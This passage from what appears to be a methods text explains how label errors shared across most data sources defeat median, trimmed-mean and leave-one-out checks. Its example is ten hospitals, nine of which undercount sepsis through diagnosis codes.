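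Errors that most sources share are the most serious for a robust aggregation rule. Suppose the outcome in the ten-hospital example is sepsis instead of death, with the same true risks of 5% and 40%. Nine hospitals rely on diagnosis codes that miss two thirds of the cases, and the tenth checks every chart. The nine would record risks of 1.7% and 13.3%. The median of the predicted risks would match these, and a trimmed mean would discard the only hospital with correct labels. Plain averaging would give 2.0% and 16.0%, which is hardly better.

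Leaving out one hospital at a time would also identify the wrong hospital as the source of the errors. A model trained on the other nine hospitals would predict 75 cases at the tenth, which recorded 225, so the accurate hospital would seem to have recorded three times as many cases as it should. Checking each hospital's labels against its own charts would show where the errors are, provided the charts contain enough information to identify the cases that the codes missed.
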